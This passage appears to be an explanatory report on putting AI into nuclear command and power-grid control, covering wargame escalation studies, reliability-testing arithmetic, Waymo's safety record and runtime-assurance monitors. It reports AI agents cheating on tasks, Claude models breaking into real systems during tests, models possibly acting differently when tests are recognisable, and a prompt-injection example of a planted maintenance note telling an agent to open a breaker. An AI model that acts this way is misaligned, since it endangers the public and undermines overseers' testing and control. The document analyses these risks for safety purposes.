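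GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne concludes that testers need to vary the time frame, because a model that looks restrained in one setting may not be in another.

The game's rules explain part of the violence. The side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. The leaders' profiles and some of the scenarios also encouraged boldness, and in one scenario the opportunity was described as one that might not come again. A model that used nuclear weapons may have been playing to win. No people played the same game, so we can't tell whether they would have been more restrained. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and developers have since released newer models.

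A larger test had much calmer results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended threatening nuclear use much more often, and threats and use together made up 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

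The two results conflict less than they seem, because Payne counts games while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. Payne's average game had about 16 turns and two players, so roughly 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it at least once, since 1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47. Payne's scoring, deadlines and opponents who hit back could account for much of the remaining difference. An adviser whom a president consults repeatedly during a crisis is in some respects more like a player in Payne's game than like someone answering a single question.

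Jensen and colleagues also found that the models gave inconsistent advice, which is a problem whatever they recommend on average. They put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual doctrines. Jensen and colleagues cite another study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. A staff officer who asked a model once, in one language, would not see this variation.

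Models had also escalated suddenly in earlier wargames. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which five models each ran eight simulated countries through a 14-day crisis and escalated in no predictable pattern. But all these experiments leave out the person who receives the advice. A president might ignore a reckless recommendation or follow a sensible-looking one that rests on an error. To measure the effect of the advice, researchers would have to give experienced officials the same crisis with and without it and compare their decisions.

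### How much should AI advise?

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, agrees that people must keep all authority over targets and launches, but wants planners to use AI to estimate how an adversary would react. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) imagines using a model to predict China's response if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. The output might be a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this estimate as only one input. Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use models if they predict reactions better than people do.

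It is hard to test whether a model's estimates of the risk of nuclear war are well calibrated. A forecaster who gives many events a 10% chance is well calibrated if about a tenth of them happen, but there has never been a nuclear exchange between great powers to check against. Human experts have the same problem, but planners could at least compare people and models on past conventional crises. Exact figures can also mislead, because "10%" looks like a measurement even if the model would have given a different number a minute later. Planners could reduce this risk by asking the question many times in different wordings and reporting the spread of answers.

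Shanahan is more cautious. He accepts that AI could stabilise relations between nuclear powers by improving early warning, helping to verify arms control treaties and making warheads safer. But he thinks that speeding up decisions or reducing human involvement in launches would probably do more harm than these uses do good. He also worries about AI that can find submarines and mobile launchers, because a country that relies on hidden weapons to retaliate might fear losing them and fire first in a crisis. Even a false belief that a rival has automated its forces could have a similar effect. He proposes that officials disclose any generative AI behind an assessment used to develop nuclear options, which would partly meet the objection to Peters.

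### Why a state might want to break the promise

Human control can make a state's nuclear threats less believable. When both sides can destroy each other, carrying out such a threat would be suicidal, so an opponent may doubt that a person would do it. A state could make the threat believable by handing control to a machine that will carry it out regardless, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window to show that he can't swerve.

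Schwartz and Horowitz tested how British members of parliament and members of the public respond to automated nuclear threats. In their scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens NATO countries with a nuclear attack if they intervene. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when an automated system would carry it out. The Soviet Perimeter system was meant to guarantee retaliation, but this finding suggests that an attacker could also use automation to keep other countries from helping its victim.

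The effect may be modest. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier paper by the pair, reported "somewhat inconsistent evidence" across three studies that automated threats are more credible or effective than others. Survey respondents also face no real attack, and a real government would have to believe that the machine existed and that nobody could switch it off. The American strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have nevertheless argued that the United States needs its own automated system, like Perimeter, to deter an attack on Washington. Because some strategists see reasons to abandon a promise of human control, it is more important that other states can check whether a government is keeping it.

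### Safety targets, reviews and verification

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that the pledges create a false sense of security because a human in the loop doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety. They want governments to agree on a result instead, for example that the chance of an accidental launch stays below 1 in 10 million a year. The US nuclear regulator set a similar target for reactors in 1986, that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of operation. The regulator illustrates this kind of rule with skydiving, where a rule would require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet but let skydivers choose between a ripcord and an automatic device.

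To see whether a design meets the target, engineers would draw an event tree, which follows one fault through every safeguard. Suppose an AI system falsely reports an attack once in ten years. Other systems fail to correct the error 1 time in 100, officers who check the original sensor data miss it 1 time in 100, and the leader orders a launch because of it 1 time in 100. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million a year, which is exactly the limit. Now suppose the officers can see only the merged picture and miss the error half the time. The risk rises to 1 in 200,000 a year, 50 times the limit, even though the number of people in the loop is the same.

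The method is useful for comparing designs, but nobody could confirm a figure as small as 1 in 10 million from experience. The nine states have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years. With no accidental launches in that time, statistics can rule out only rates above about 1 in 170 per country per year. Any lower figure depends on estimates of how people behave, which Saltini and Pan admit the method handles poorly, so they would keep defence in depth as well. They think trying to estimate the risk would be worthwhile even if governments found they could not do so with any confidence, because that would show how little the promise of human control guarantees.

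The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, by Isabelle Williams, proposes that every nuclear-armed country conduct fail-safe reviews that cover AI. These are regular, independent examinations of whether nuclear weapons and the systems around them are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use, and each government could start alone. Williams wants the reviews to question old assumptions, such as that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Reviewers with security clearance could see what no foreign inspector would, including which models contribute to the president's briefings. But a rival could not know whether a secret review was honest or whether anyone acted on it.

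Checking another country's promise would be much harder. At the launch end of the chain, inspectors could in principle look for consoles that need two people and locks that need a code. They would also have to examine the software, which its owner could change as soon as they left. At the warning end, they would need a list of every model that influences an assessment, along with each model's inputs and records of its outputs. No government would readily share this information, because an enemy could use it to blind or deceive the system. Saltini and Pan prefer a safety target partly because fixed rules about AI are so hard to verify, but a target is also hard to verify, because the other side would need to see the event tree and the evidence behind each number.

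Governments could take some smaller steps without opening up their command systems. They could agree on what "informing" and "executing" include, name the tasks they will never give to AI, and tell each other how they test their safeguards. An armed force could also feed a false merged picture into an exercise and record how often its own officers catch the error from the separate sensor displays. According to the Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations*, the major nuclear-armed states have not agreed on how to put human control into practice or enforce it, and are not holding talks on the subject.

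## What it means for an AI system to be hard to predict

A safety target such as the one Saltini and Pan propose is useful only if engineers can estimate how often a system will fail. This is difficult for AI systems because they are often hard to predict. "Hard to predict" can mean four things, and a system can fit any one of these meanings without fitting the others.

### Four kinds of unpredictability

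Some systems give different outputs for the same input. A program that schedules a night guard's patrols might pick each start time at random so that thieves cannot learn the pattern. Nobody can predict when tonight's patrol will start, but anyone can read the rule, and it stays the same all year. Correct behaviour is also easy to state, because every start time should be equally likely. The randomness in language models is one reason Jensen and colleagues got conflicting advice from the same model on the same question.

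Other systems are opaque, meaning that nobody can tell from their inner workings why they produce a given output. Suppose an engineer trains a small neural network, a common kind of learned model, to play noughts and crosses. A person reading the numbers inside it can't tell why it chooses a move. But it always makes the same move in the same position, and the game has fewer than 6,000 positions, so a computer can quickly record its move in each one and compare it with the known best moves. After that, the engineer can predict the network's move in any position.

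Performance can also change when conditions differ from those in the training data. A simple formula for forecasting electricity demand might add 50 megawatts for every degree the temperature falls, because that figure fitted the last ten winters, all of them mild. The formula always gives the same answer for the same temperature, its arithmetic is easy to follow, and its forecasts can be checked against the next day's meter readings. But at −20 °C, people plug in extra heaters, and demand rises much faster than the formula predicts.

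Finally, there may be no complete statement of what the system should do. A grid company might keep a printed list of the order in which districts lose power during a shortage. The list is fixed and was made without training data, and anyone who reads it knows which district will lose power next. But nobody can write down everything that a right decision would take into account. Following the list may keep the hospital supplied but cut power to a patient on a ventilator at home, or to the pump that keeps a road tunnel dry. Testers cannot count the list's failures until they agree on what a failure is.

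A language-model agent in a control room could have all four properties, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Removing the randomness makes answers repeatable, but they can still be wrong. Checking every input makes up for opacity in noughts and crosses, but it is impractical for a power grid with 300 breakers, each open or closed, which has more possible arrangements than the observable universe has atoms. Engineers can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but only if somebody can write the specification. A safe envelope, a set of fixed limits that a simpler separate system enforces, doesn't require anyone to predict the model.

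### How long a test would have to run

When engineers cannot check every input, they can run the system many times and count the failures. Suppose it fails with probability r on each trial, and one trial does not affect the next. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use this approximation for software that runs continuously. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r, testers need a clean run so long that a system failing at rate r would get through it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The number of clean trials they need is therefore:

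n ≈ 3/r

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it takes about 47,000 trials in total. For a system that runs all the time, testers count hours instead of trials.

Some reliability targets are far stricter. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed that software in the most critical roles usually lacked a rigorous demonstration that it met its target. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that requirements of less than one failure per billion hours had prompted the earlier paper. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 340 years.

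IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. It has one scale for functions that act rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions that act often or continuously. Applying the 3/r rule to the upper limit of each level gives the amount of testing needed to qualify:

| Level | Failures when needed (rare use) | Clean trials | Failures per hour (continuous use) | Clean running time |
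|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 1 in 10 | 30 | under 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | under 1 in 100 | 300 | under 1 in a million | 340 years |
| 3 | under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | under 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | under 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

If testers can stage a realistic emergency every minute, testing can support even level 4 for a shutdown system, because 30,000 emergencies would take about three weeks. Butler and Finelli make a similar exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) also argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Continuous control is much harder to test, because level 1 requires running 34 copies of the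 system for a year and level 4 requires 34,000. For software, the standard mostly prescribes development methods for each level instead of requiring a measured failure rate.

Fixing each bug as it appears doesn't make testing a practical way to reach very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli took six programs from an earlier experiment and projected how their failure rates would fall as programmers removed more bugs. In one program, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. But the remaining bugs rarely cause failures, so they take longer to find. To reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, testers would have to wait between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, for the last bug that needs fixing to appear.

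Taking a vote among several versions of a program doesn't solve the problem either, because the versions can fail together. If they did so once in 10 million hours on average, a 100-year test would probably not reveal it.

The 3/r rule also assumes that the system stays the same. After an update, the failure-free record covers only the old version. In a conventional program, engineers can sometimes show that a change to the screen layout cannot affect the code that opens a breaker. Retraining a model can change millions of numbers at once, and nobody can trace which answers will change. If a developer updates a model every three months, one copy runs for about 2,200 hours between updates, so even a perfect record supports only a claim of less than one failure a month. The old version's record is still some evidence about the new one, since the two usually behave alike, but the formula gives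 no way to calculate how much weight that evidence deserves.

The count of failure-free hours also restarts when conditions change. If storms make up 1% of a test, 30,000 hours without a failure include only 300 hours of storm. Those 300 hours are enough to claim less than one failure per 100 hours of storm, which is a poor guarantee for a power grid.

### What Waymo's record can show

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has one of the largest records of an AI system doing a dangerous job without a person at the controls. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is roughly 180 crashes, compared with more than 1,000 for human drivers. About three of Waymo's crashes caused serious injury or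 death, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

Waymo made this comparison itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal government, and other researchers can download the data. To estimate the rate for human drivers, Waymo assumed that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found a similar effect over about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is strong, largely because injuries are common enough to count.

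Deaths are much rarer, at a little more than one per 100 million miles driven on US roads. By the 3/r rule, showing a rate below one per 100 million would take 300 million miles without a death, which is more than Waymo had driven. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a separate result on fatal crashes. To fill the gap, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but only about the kinds of crash that human drivers already have.

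A disaster involving the whole fleet would be even harder to rule out. Miles count as separate trials only if the cars fail separately, and a bad update could cause the same error in all of them on the same day. Evidence about that kind of event is better measured in years of service. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, and six years without a fleet-wide disaster support only the claim that such disasters happen less than once every two years.

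Waymo also pools the miles driven by all its software versions, because splitting them up would leave too few for each. The company points out that studies of automatic emergency braking do the same. But in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says that constant changes to the cars and software make it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. Waymo does not rely on those miles alone. Before it releases a new version, it makes a safety case, a structured argument that draws on several kinds of evidence. It later uses the crash record to check whether such arguments were right.

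Where the cars drove also matters. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) pointed out that the cars in the data kept to urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance, and the company's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a section of US Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. In a separate incident, a car appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then paused its freeway rides nationwide.

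These incidents left the injury figures unchanged, because by Waymo's account nobody was hurt and nothing collided. A crash count doesn't include dangers that have not yet caused a crash. Three cars entering the same closure also suggests a common cause, which is to be expected when cars run the same software. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, and corrective actions had followed, but they evidently had not solved the problem. People drive into roadworks too, so the incidents don't establish that Waymo is more dangerous than a human driver on a freeway. They do show that a good record on city streets was not enough evidence that the cars would be safe on freeways.

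### Leading models in late 2026

How reliable a general-purpose model appears depends heavily on what testers choose to measure, because the model does thousands of jobs. Waymo's software is easier to assess because it does one job and people broadly agree on what counts as a crash.

One measure is how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of admitting that it did not know (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). The firm put the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026).

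The rates of 59% and 4% are shares of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not of all questions. Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions about a grid correctly. Of the remaining 200, the model with the 59% rate answers 118 wrongly, while the model with the 4% rate answers 8 wrongly and leaves 192 unanswered. An operator can look up those 192, but she has no way to tell which of the first model's 918 answers are the 118 wrong ones.

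The two Gemini models also show why testing has to start over after an update. Carbon scored nine points higher than its predecessor, Argon, on the firm's general index, yet it guessed nearly three times as often. A company that had tested Argon and then switched to the higher-scoring model would have got a worse result on this measure, though the models' settings may account for some of the difference.

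The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on their tasks across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But GPT-6.2 Astra had the worst guessing rate of the four models discussed earlier, so a deployer cannot infer either rate from the other.

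Even a cheating rate of 0.8% is about 1 run in 125, while a safety function at level 3 of IEC 61508 must fail less than 1 time in 1,000. This comparison is rough because cheating on a task does not always cause harm, and a test designed to catch cheating may offer more opportunities for it than ordinary work does.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A failure rate would not capture this behaviour well. CNN's *An AI model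 from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reported that Meta had confirmed a similar incident.

The models acted on the false statement about a simulation despite evidence against it, so it had much the same effect as the stale maintenance record in the grid example. Because Anthropic was assessing its own products and the testers had asked for attacks, the incidents can't be used to estimate how often such behavior occurs in ordinary work. They do suggest that testing itself carries risk, since isolation from the internet was supposed to keep the tests harmless and one mistake removed it. They also raise a problem for the 3/r rule, which holds only if the system behaves the same way in tests and in use. If a model is more or less careful when its surroundings look like a test, a long run of clean trials may be evidence only of how it behaves in tests.

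### Human operators are unpredictable too

People also fit all four descriptions. An operator may decide the same case differently on different days. Her account of her own reasons can be wrong, like those of the pilots who falsely remembered seeing confirming signs. She may do badly in an emergency she has never practised, and no manual lists every correct decision.

Human operators have not undergone 340,000 years of testing either. Engineers' safety calculations often assume human error rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 per task, and testing can show whether a machine does better. About 3,000 trials without an error would show a rate below 1 in 1,000. It would therefore be unreasonable to require an AI system to be perfectly predictable before using it. Waymo's injury record suggests that a machine can do a dangerous job more safely than people even if nobody can fully explain its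 decisions.

An AI system can pose more risk than human operators with the same error rate per decision, because copies of one model can all fail together, which operators in different control rooms rarely do. Working faster also produces more errors in the same amount of time. A person who carries out 50 switching steps a shift and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong makes a mistake every 20 shifts on average, while an agent with the same error rate that carries out 5,000 steps a shift averages five mistakes per shift.

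Colleagues also have long experience of how people fail. They can often hear over the phone that someone is tired or confused, while a language model's wrong answer may read as fluently as a right one. The power industry has always guarded against operators' mistakes with relays, interlocks and colleagues who could object. An AI system that takes over an operator's job with the same error rate would need at least as much protection.

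## Should hard-to-predict AI be connected to critical infrastructure?

The protection an AI system needs depends on what it can reach. A company can choose among several degrees of connection. The table shows where each one falls on the Purdue levels, which run from sensors and motors at level 0 to the business network at levels 4 and 5.

| Degree of connection | What the AI does at the grid company | Where it sits |
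|---|---|---|
| Data copied out | Predicts from copied measurements which transformers will need repair | Levels 4 and 5, with no route back to the equipment |
| Advice to operators | Suggests switching steps, which the operator carries out with the ordinary controls | Level 3, sometimes level 2 |
| Action after approval | Prepares a command, which goes out once the operator approves it | Level 2 or 3, with commands passing down to level 1 |
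| Action within a safe envelope | Sends commands by itself, but a separate system blocks any that break fixed limits | Agent at level 2 or 3, limits enforced at level 1 |
| Free action | Sends commands by itself, with nothing to block them | Level 2 or 3, with direct access to levels 1 and 0 |

CISA and its partners also list small trained models that run inside level 1 controllers for jobs such as balancing loads, so some trained models already operate very close to the equipment.

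The language-model tools that laboratories and suppliers describe for grid control rooms mostly give advice. EPRI (2026), the US power industry's research institute, offers a tool called aLLarMa that answers plain-English questions about alarms and picks out the critical ones. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) describes a similar tool from a US national laboratory that runs on the company's premises, so the data need not leave the site. Some factories have let other kinds of learned model control equipment directly. In 2022 the Japanese firm Yokogawa let one run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days, adjusting valves that staff had previously worked by hand. The plant's owner adopted it permanently the next year.

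### The argument against connection

The case against letting hard-to-predict AI control infrastructure rests on four premises:

1. A failure can do severe harm and spread far beyond the place where it starts.
2. Nobody can show by testing that dangerous behaviour is rare enough.
3. People cannot step in fast enough to stop it.
4. The connection gives attackers a way in.

The premise about attackers can support much of the conclusion without the two before it, because even a perfectly reliable agent is dangerous if someone else can steer it. But the conclusion also depends on two assumptions missing from the list, namely that no other safeguard can limit the harm and that the benefits are too small to justify the remaining risk.

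### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint task force of the two governments traced the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. At 2:14 p.m., the alarm software in its control room failed without alerting the operators, who took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and shut off, and each loss put more load on the remaining lines. Staff at neighbouring companies phoned to ask about the trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators at first trusted their screens. Shortly before 4:06 another major line shut off. The failure then spread across parts of eight states and Ontario in about seven minutes. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York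 City.

The blackout supports the premise about severity, at least for a large transmission grid. The premise is much weaker for other systems a utility owns. An agent that controls one town's street lighting can leave the streets dark but can't start a cascading failure.

The alarm software that failed in 2003 followed fixed rules and used no AI. It failed because of a race condition, a bug that appears only when two processes use the same data at the same moment. Its maker, GE Energy, said the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug. By the 3/r rule for testing, that record supports a claim of less than one failure per million hours. Ordinary software can therefore also fail rarely, silently and with terrible results, so a company that refuses AI still has to guard against such failures.

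The alarm software could not move any equipment either. An AI tool that sorts alarms could do similar damage by ranking the crucial one low, so a tool that only advises can still cause harm. A company can have the tool send a test alarm every minute and alert staff when one fails to arrive. That would show when the tool has stopped working, but not when it is ranking alarms badly, so operators would still need the full, unsorted list beside it.

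### Testing, reaction time and attackers

The premise about testing is true of rare disasters. It is less of an obstacle when the AI can do little damage, because a company can accept a failure rate high enough to measure. If the worst result is one street without power for an hour, one wrong step in 1,000 may be tolerable, and a few thousand trials can establish that the AI errs no more often than that. The premise also covers only the AI itself, not what a safeguard around it might prevent.

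The 2003 blackout gives mixed evidence on whether people can intervene in time. Nobody could have intervened during the seven-minute cascade. But FirstEnergy's alarms failed almost two hours before the cascade began, so its operators had enough time to act, though they lacked the information to do so. The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time would have prevented the cascade.

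Designers can also partly choose how fast an agent acts. An overloaded transformer usually takes many minutes to reach a damaging temperature, so the grid company could show each of its agent's commands to the operator two minutes before sending it. Relays already handle faults that need a response within a fraction of a second. CISA and its partners rightly say that problems with an AI that controls equipment can escalate before operators notice, which is mainly a reason not to give AI tasks that can't be slowed down.

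How much the connection helps attackers depends on its direction. CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the industrial network and give the AI no lasting access back in. Some companies enforce this with a data diode, a device with only a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other. An attacker who takes over the model then cannot send commands through that link. But the agencies warn that a central store of operational data could still help attackers plan more precise physical damage.

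If a model's output can lead to a command, an attacker may be able to use the model to operate the breakers. With a language model, the attacker may not need to break into a computer. They can use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the model will read as part of its work. For example, a dishonest contractor could add a line to a maintenance note telling the agent to open a certain breaker, and the agent might do it. The premise about attackers therefore holds for every degree of connection that lets the AI act. It partly holds when the AI only gives advice, since an operator may follow a recommendation that an attacker has manipulated.

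### A simple controller around a complex one

The main reply to this argument is that engineers do not have to predict the AI if something simpler can always stop it. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. Engineers now call this family of methods runtime assurance, because the checking happens while the system runs.

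*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a design in which a complex, unverified controller does the normal work. A monitor watches for an imminent breach of the safety limits, and when it detects one, a switch hands control to a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. The backup has to keep the system safe but doesn't have to do the job well. US F-16 fighters carry a system of this kind, Auto GCAS, in which the pilot is the unverified controller. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the backup rolls it upright and pulls up.

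At the grid company, it could work like this on the night the transformer overheats:

1. The agent proposes opening the breaker on the first cable.
2. The monitor reads the current on both cables from its own sensors, without consulting the maintenance record, and works out who would still have power afterwards.
3. It finds no current on the second cable. Opening the breaker would cut off the hospital, which breaks a fixed limit, so the monitor blocks the command.
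4. The backup controller takes over and cools the transformer in a way that engineers approved months ago, by disconnecting factories that accept such cuts in return for cheaper power.
5. The agent gets control back only when the temperature is well below the limit and a person has looked at what happened.

The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to work. Suppose the transformer suffers damage above 120 °C and warms by at most 2 °C a minute. The backup needs 4 minutes to bring the load down, and the sensor may read 2 °C too low. The latest safe moment to take over is when the sensor reads:

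120 − (2 × 4) − 2 = 110 °C

If the backup needed 10 minutes, the figure would be 98 °C. The agent would then have almost no room to work on a transformer that often runs at 95 °C in summer. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that the complex controller's freedom depends on how large a region engineers can certify as safe for the backup. They enlarge that region for mobile robots by switching among several backups as conditions change.

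The backup controller does not always need to be verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that uses checks during operation instead. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16s and sometimes gave unsafe commands, yet the design provably prevented collisions. The proof applies to the researchers' model of the aircraft.

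Simplex largely answers the premise about testing, but the agent's behaviour still matters. Suppose the monitor lets through 1 unsafe command in 10,000. If the agent proposes one unsafe command a week, one gets through about every 190 years. If an update raises that to ten a day, one gets through about every 2.7 years. The company could limit this risk by disconnecting the agent for the rest of the month after five blocked commands. At most about 60 unsafe commands a year would then reach the monitor, and one would get through about every 170 years however badly the agent behaved.

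### Where safe envelopes fail

That arithmetic holds only if the monitor fails at random. If the engineers forgot to include a limit, the monitor will let through every command that exceeds that limit.

Some limits are hard to write down. The grid company can list its hospitals, but suppose the water works has sent its emergency generator away for repair, so that a power cut that would have been harmless last week would now stop the pumps. The grid's sensors would not detect this. An operator might have heard about it from a colleague at the water works, and the company could ask large customers to report such changes, but no list will include everything that matters.

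Simplex also needs a safe state that the backup controller can bring the system to. A lift can stop, and an aircraft near the ground can usually climb. On a power grid, cutting the supply is itself the harm to be avoided, so the backup may only be able to select the least harmful outage.

Actions that are safe individually can also be harmful in combination. Suppose a line between two grid companies has 150 megawatts to spare. Each company's agent proposes to move 100 megawatts onto it, and each company's monitor approves because 100 is less than 150. Together the agents overload the line by 50 megawatts. Something similar happened in the 2003 blackout, which spread as relays shut off overloaded lines that had no short circuit, each protecting its own line as its engineers had intended.

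*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) calls the extension of Simplex to several interacting parts "non-trivial". It proposes contracts under which each part is guaranteed to behave in a certain way as long as the parts it interacts with meet their own contracts. The two grid companies, for example, could each promise to add no more than 75 megawatts. This is safe, but it wastes capacity whenever one company needs 100 megawatts and the other needs none. The contracts also cover only the interactions that somebody thought of, which is the difficulty Perrow described in complex systems.

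A safe envelope works best where engineers can measure everything that matters, the system has a safe state to return to, and few other controllers act on the same equipment. Cooling a building meets these conditions quite well, much better than running a regional grid does. Since 2018 Google has let AI control the cooling in some of its data centres, with local controls that check each command against fixed limits and staff who can take over at any time.

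### What security agencies and regulators advise

CISA and its partners published the most detailed official advice on AI in industrial control on 3 December 2025. They warn against letting large language models make safety decisions, because these models can invent plausible falsehoods and may not be reliable enough. They don't reject AI in general, but they want companies to ask first whether an established tool would do the job. NSA (2025), one of the agencies, summarises the test as whether clear benefits outweigh the risks.

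For companies that go ahead, the agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They also recommend that companies be able to return any process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control, and that they set the performance level below which they will do so. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or the feel of a vibrating machine. These checks would give operators the separate information they need to act as a layer of control.

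The guidance is weaker on hard cases. It doesn't settle whether reducing the load on a hot transformer is a safety decision. A company could resolve this by counting any command that might cut off a listed customer as a safety decision. In the agencies' worked example, a model predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk they name is that the company might replace equipment too early. Missing a failing generator would surely be worse. The advice is also voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing.

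Nuclear regulators have moved slowly on AI, partly by design. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its British and Canadian counterparts issued joint principles in September 2024. According to MeriTalk, their report called the pace of AI "somewhat antithetical to the slow and methodical change process" of the nuclear industry. In February 2025, Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reported that the NRC was still deciding whether particular uses of AI needed their own requirements. The NRC published an AI plan in September 2025 and was still discussing regulatory and technical questions at a public workshop in September 2026.

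Existing nuclear guidance is written for plants run by people. Nuclear Engineering International lists parts of it that would not fit a plant run by AI. Some guides explain how to keep the control room's air breathable, but if nobody worked there, the aim might become protecting the equipment. Many more rely on staff to carry out periodic tests by hand. According to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, one goal of a project at the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency is technical guidance on safety envelopes and on how to validate AI. Participants thought the industry's long study of human decisions could help set expectations for AI.

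The grid standards body NERC says in a white paper, quoted by the American Public Power Association, that real-time work demands ever more "cognition, attention, vigilance, knowledge, and abstract reasoning" from operators, leading many companies to consider AI. The EU classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, and imposes extra legal duties.

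### What refusal costs

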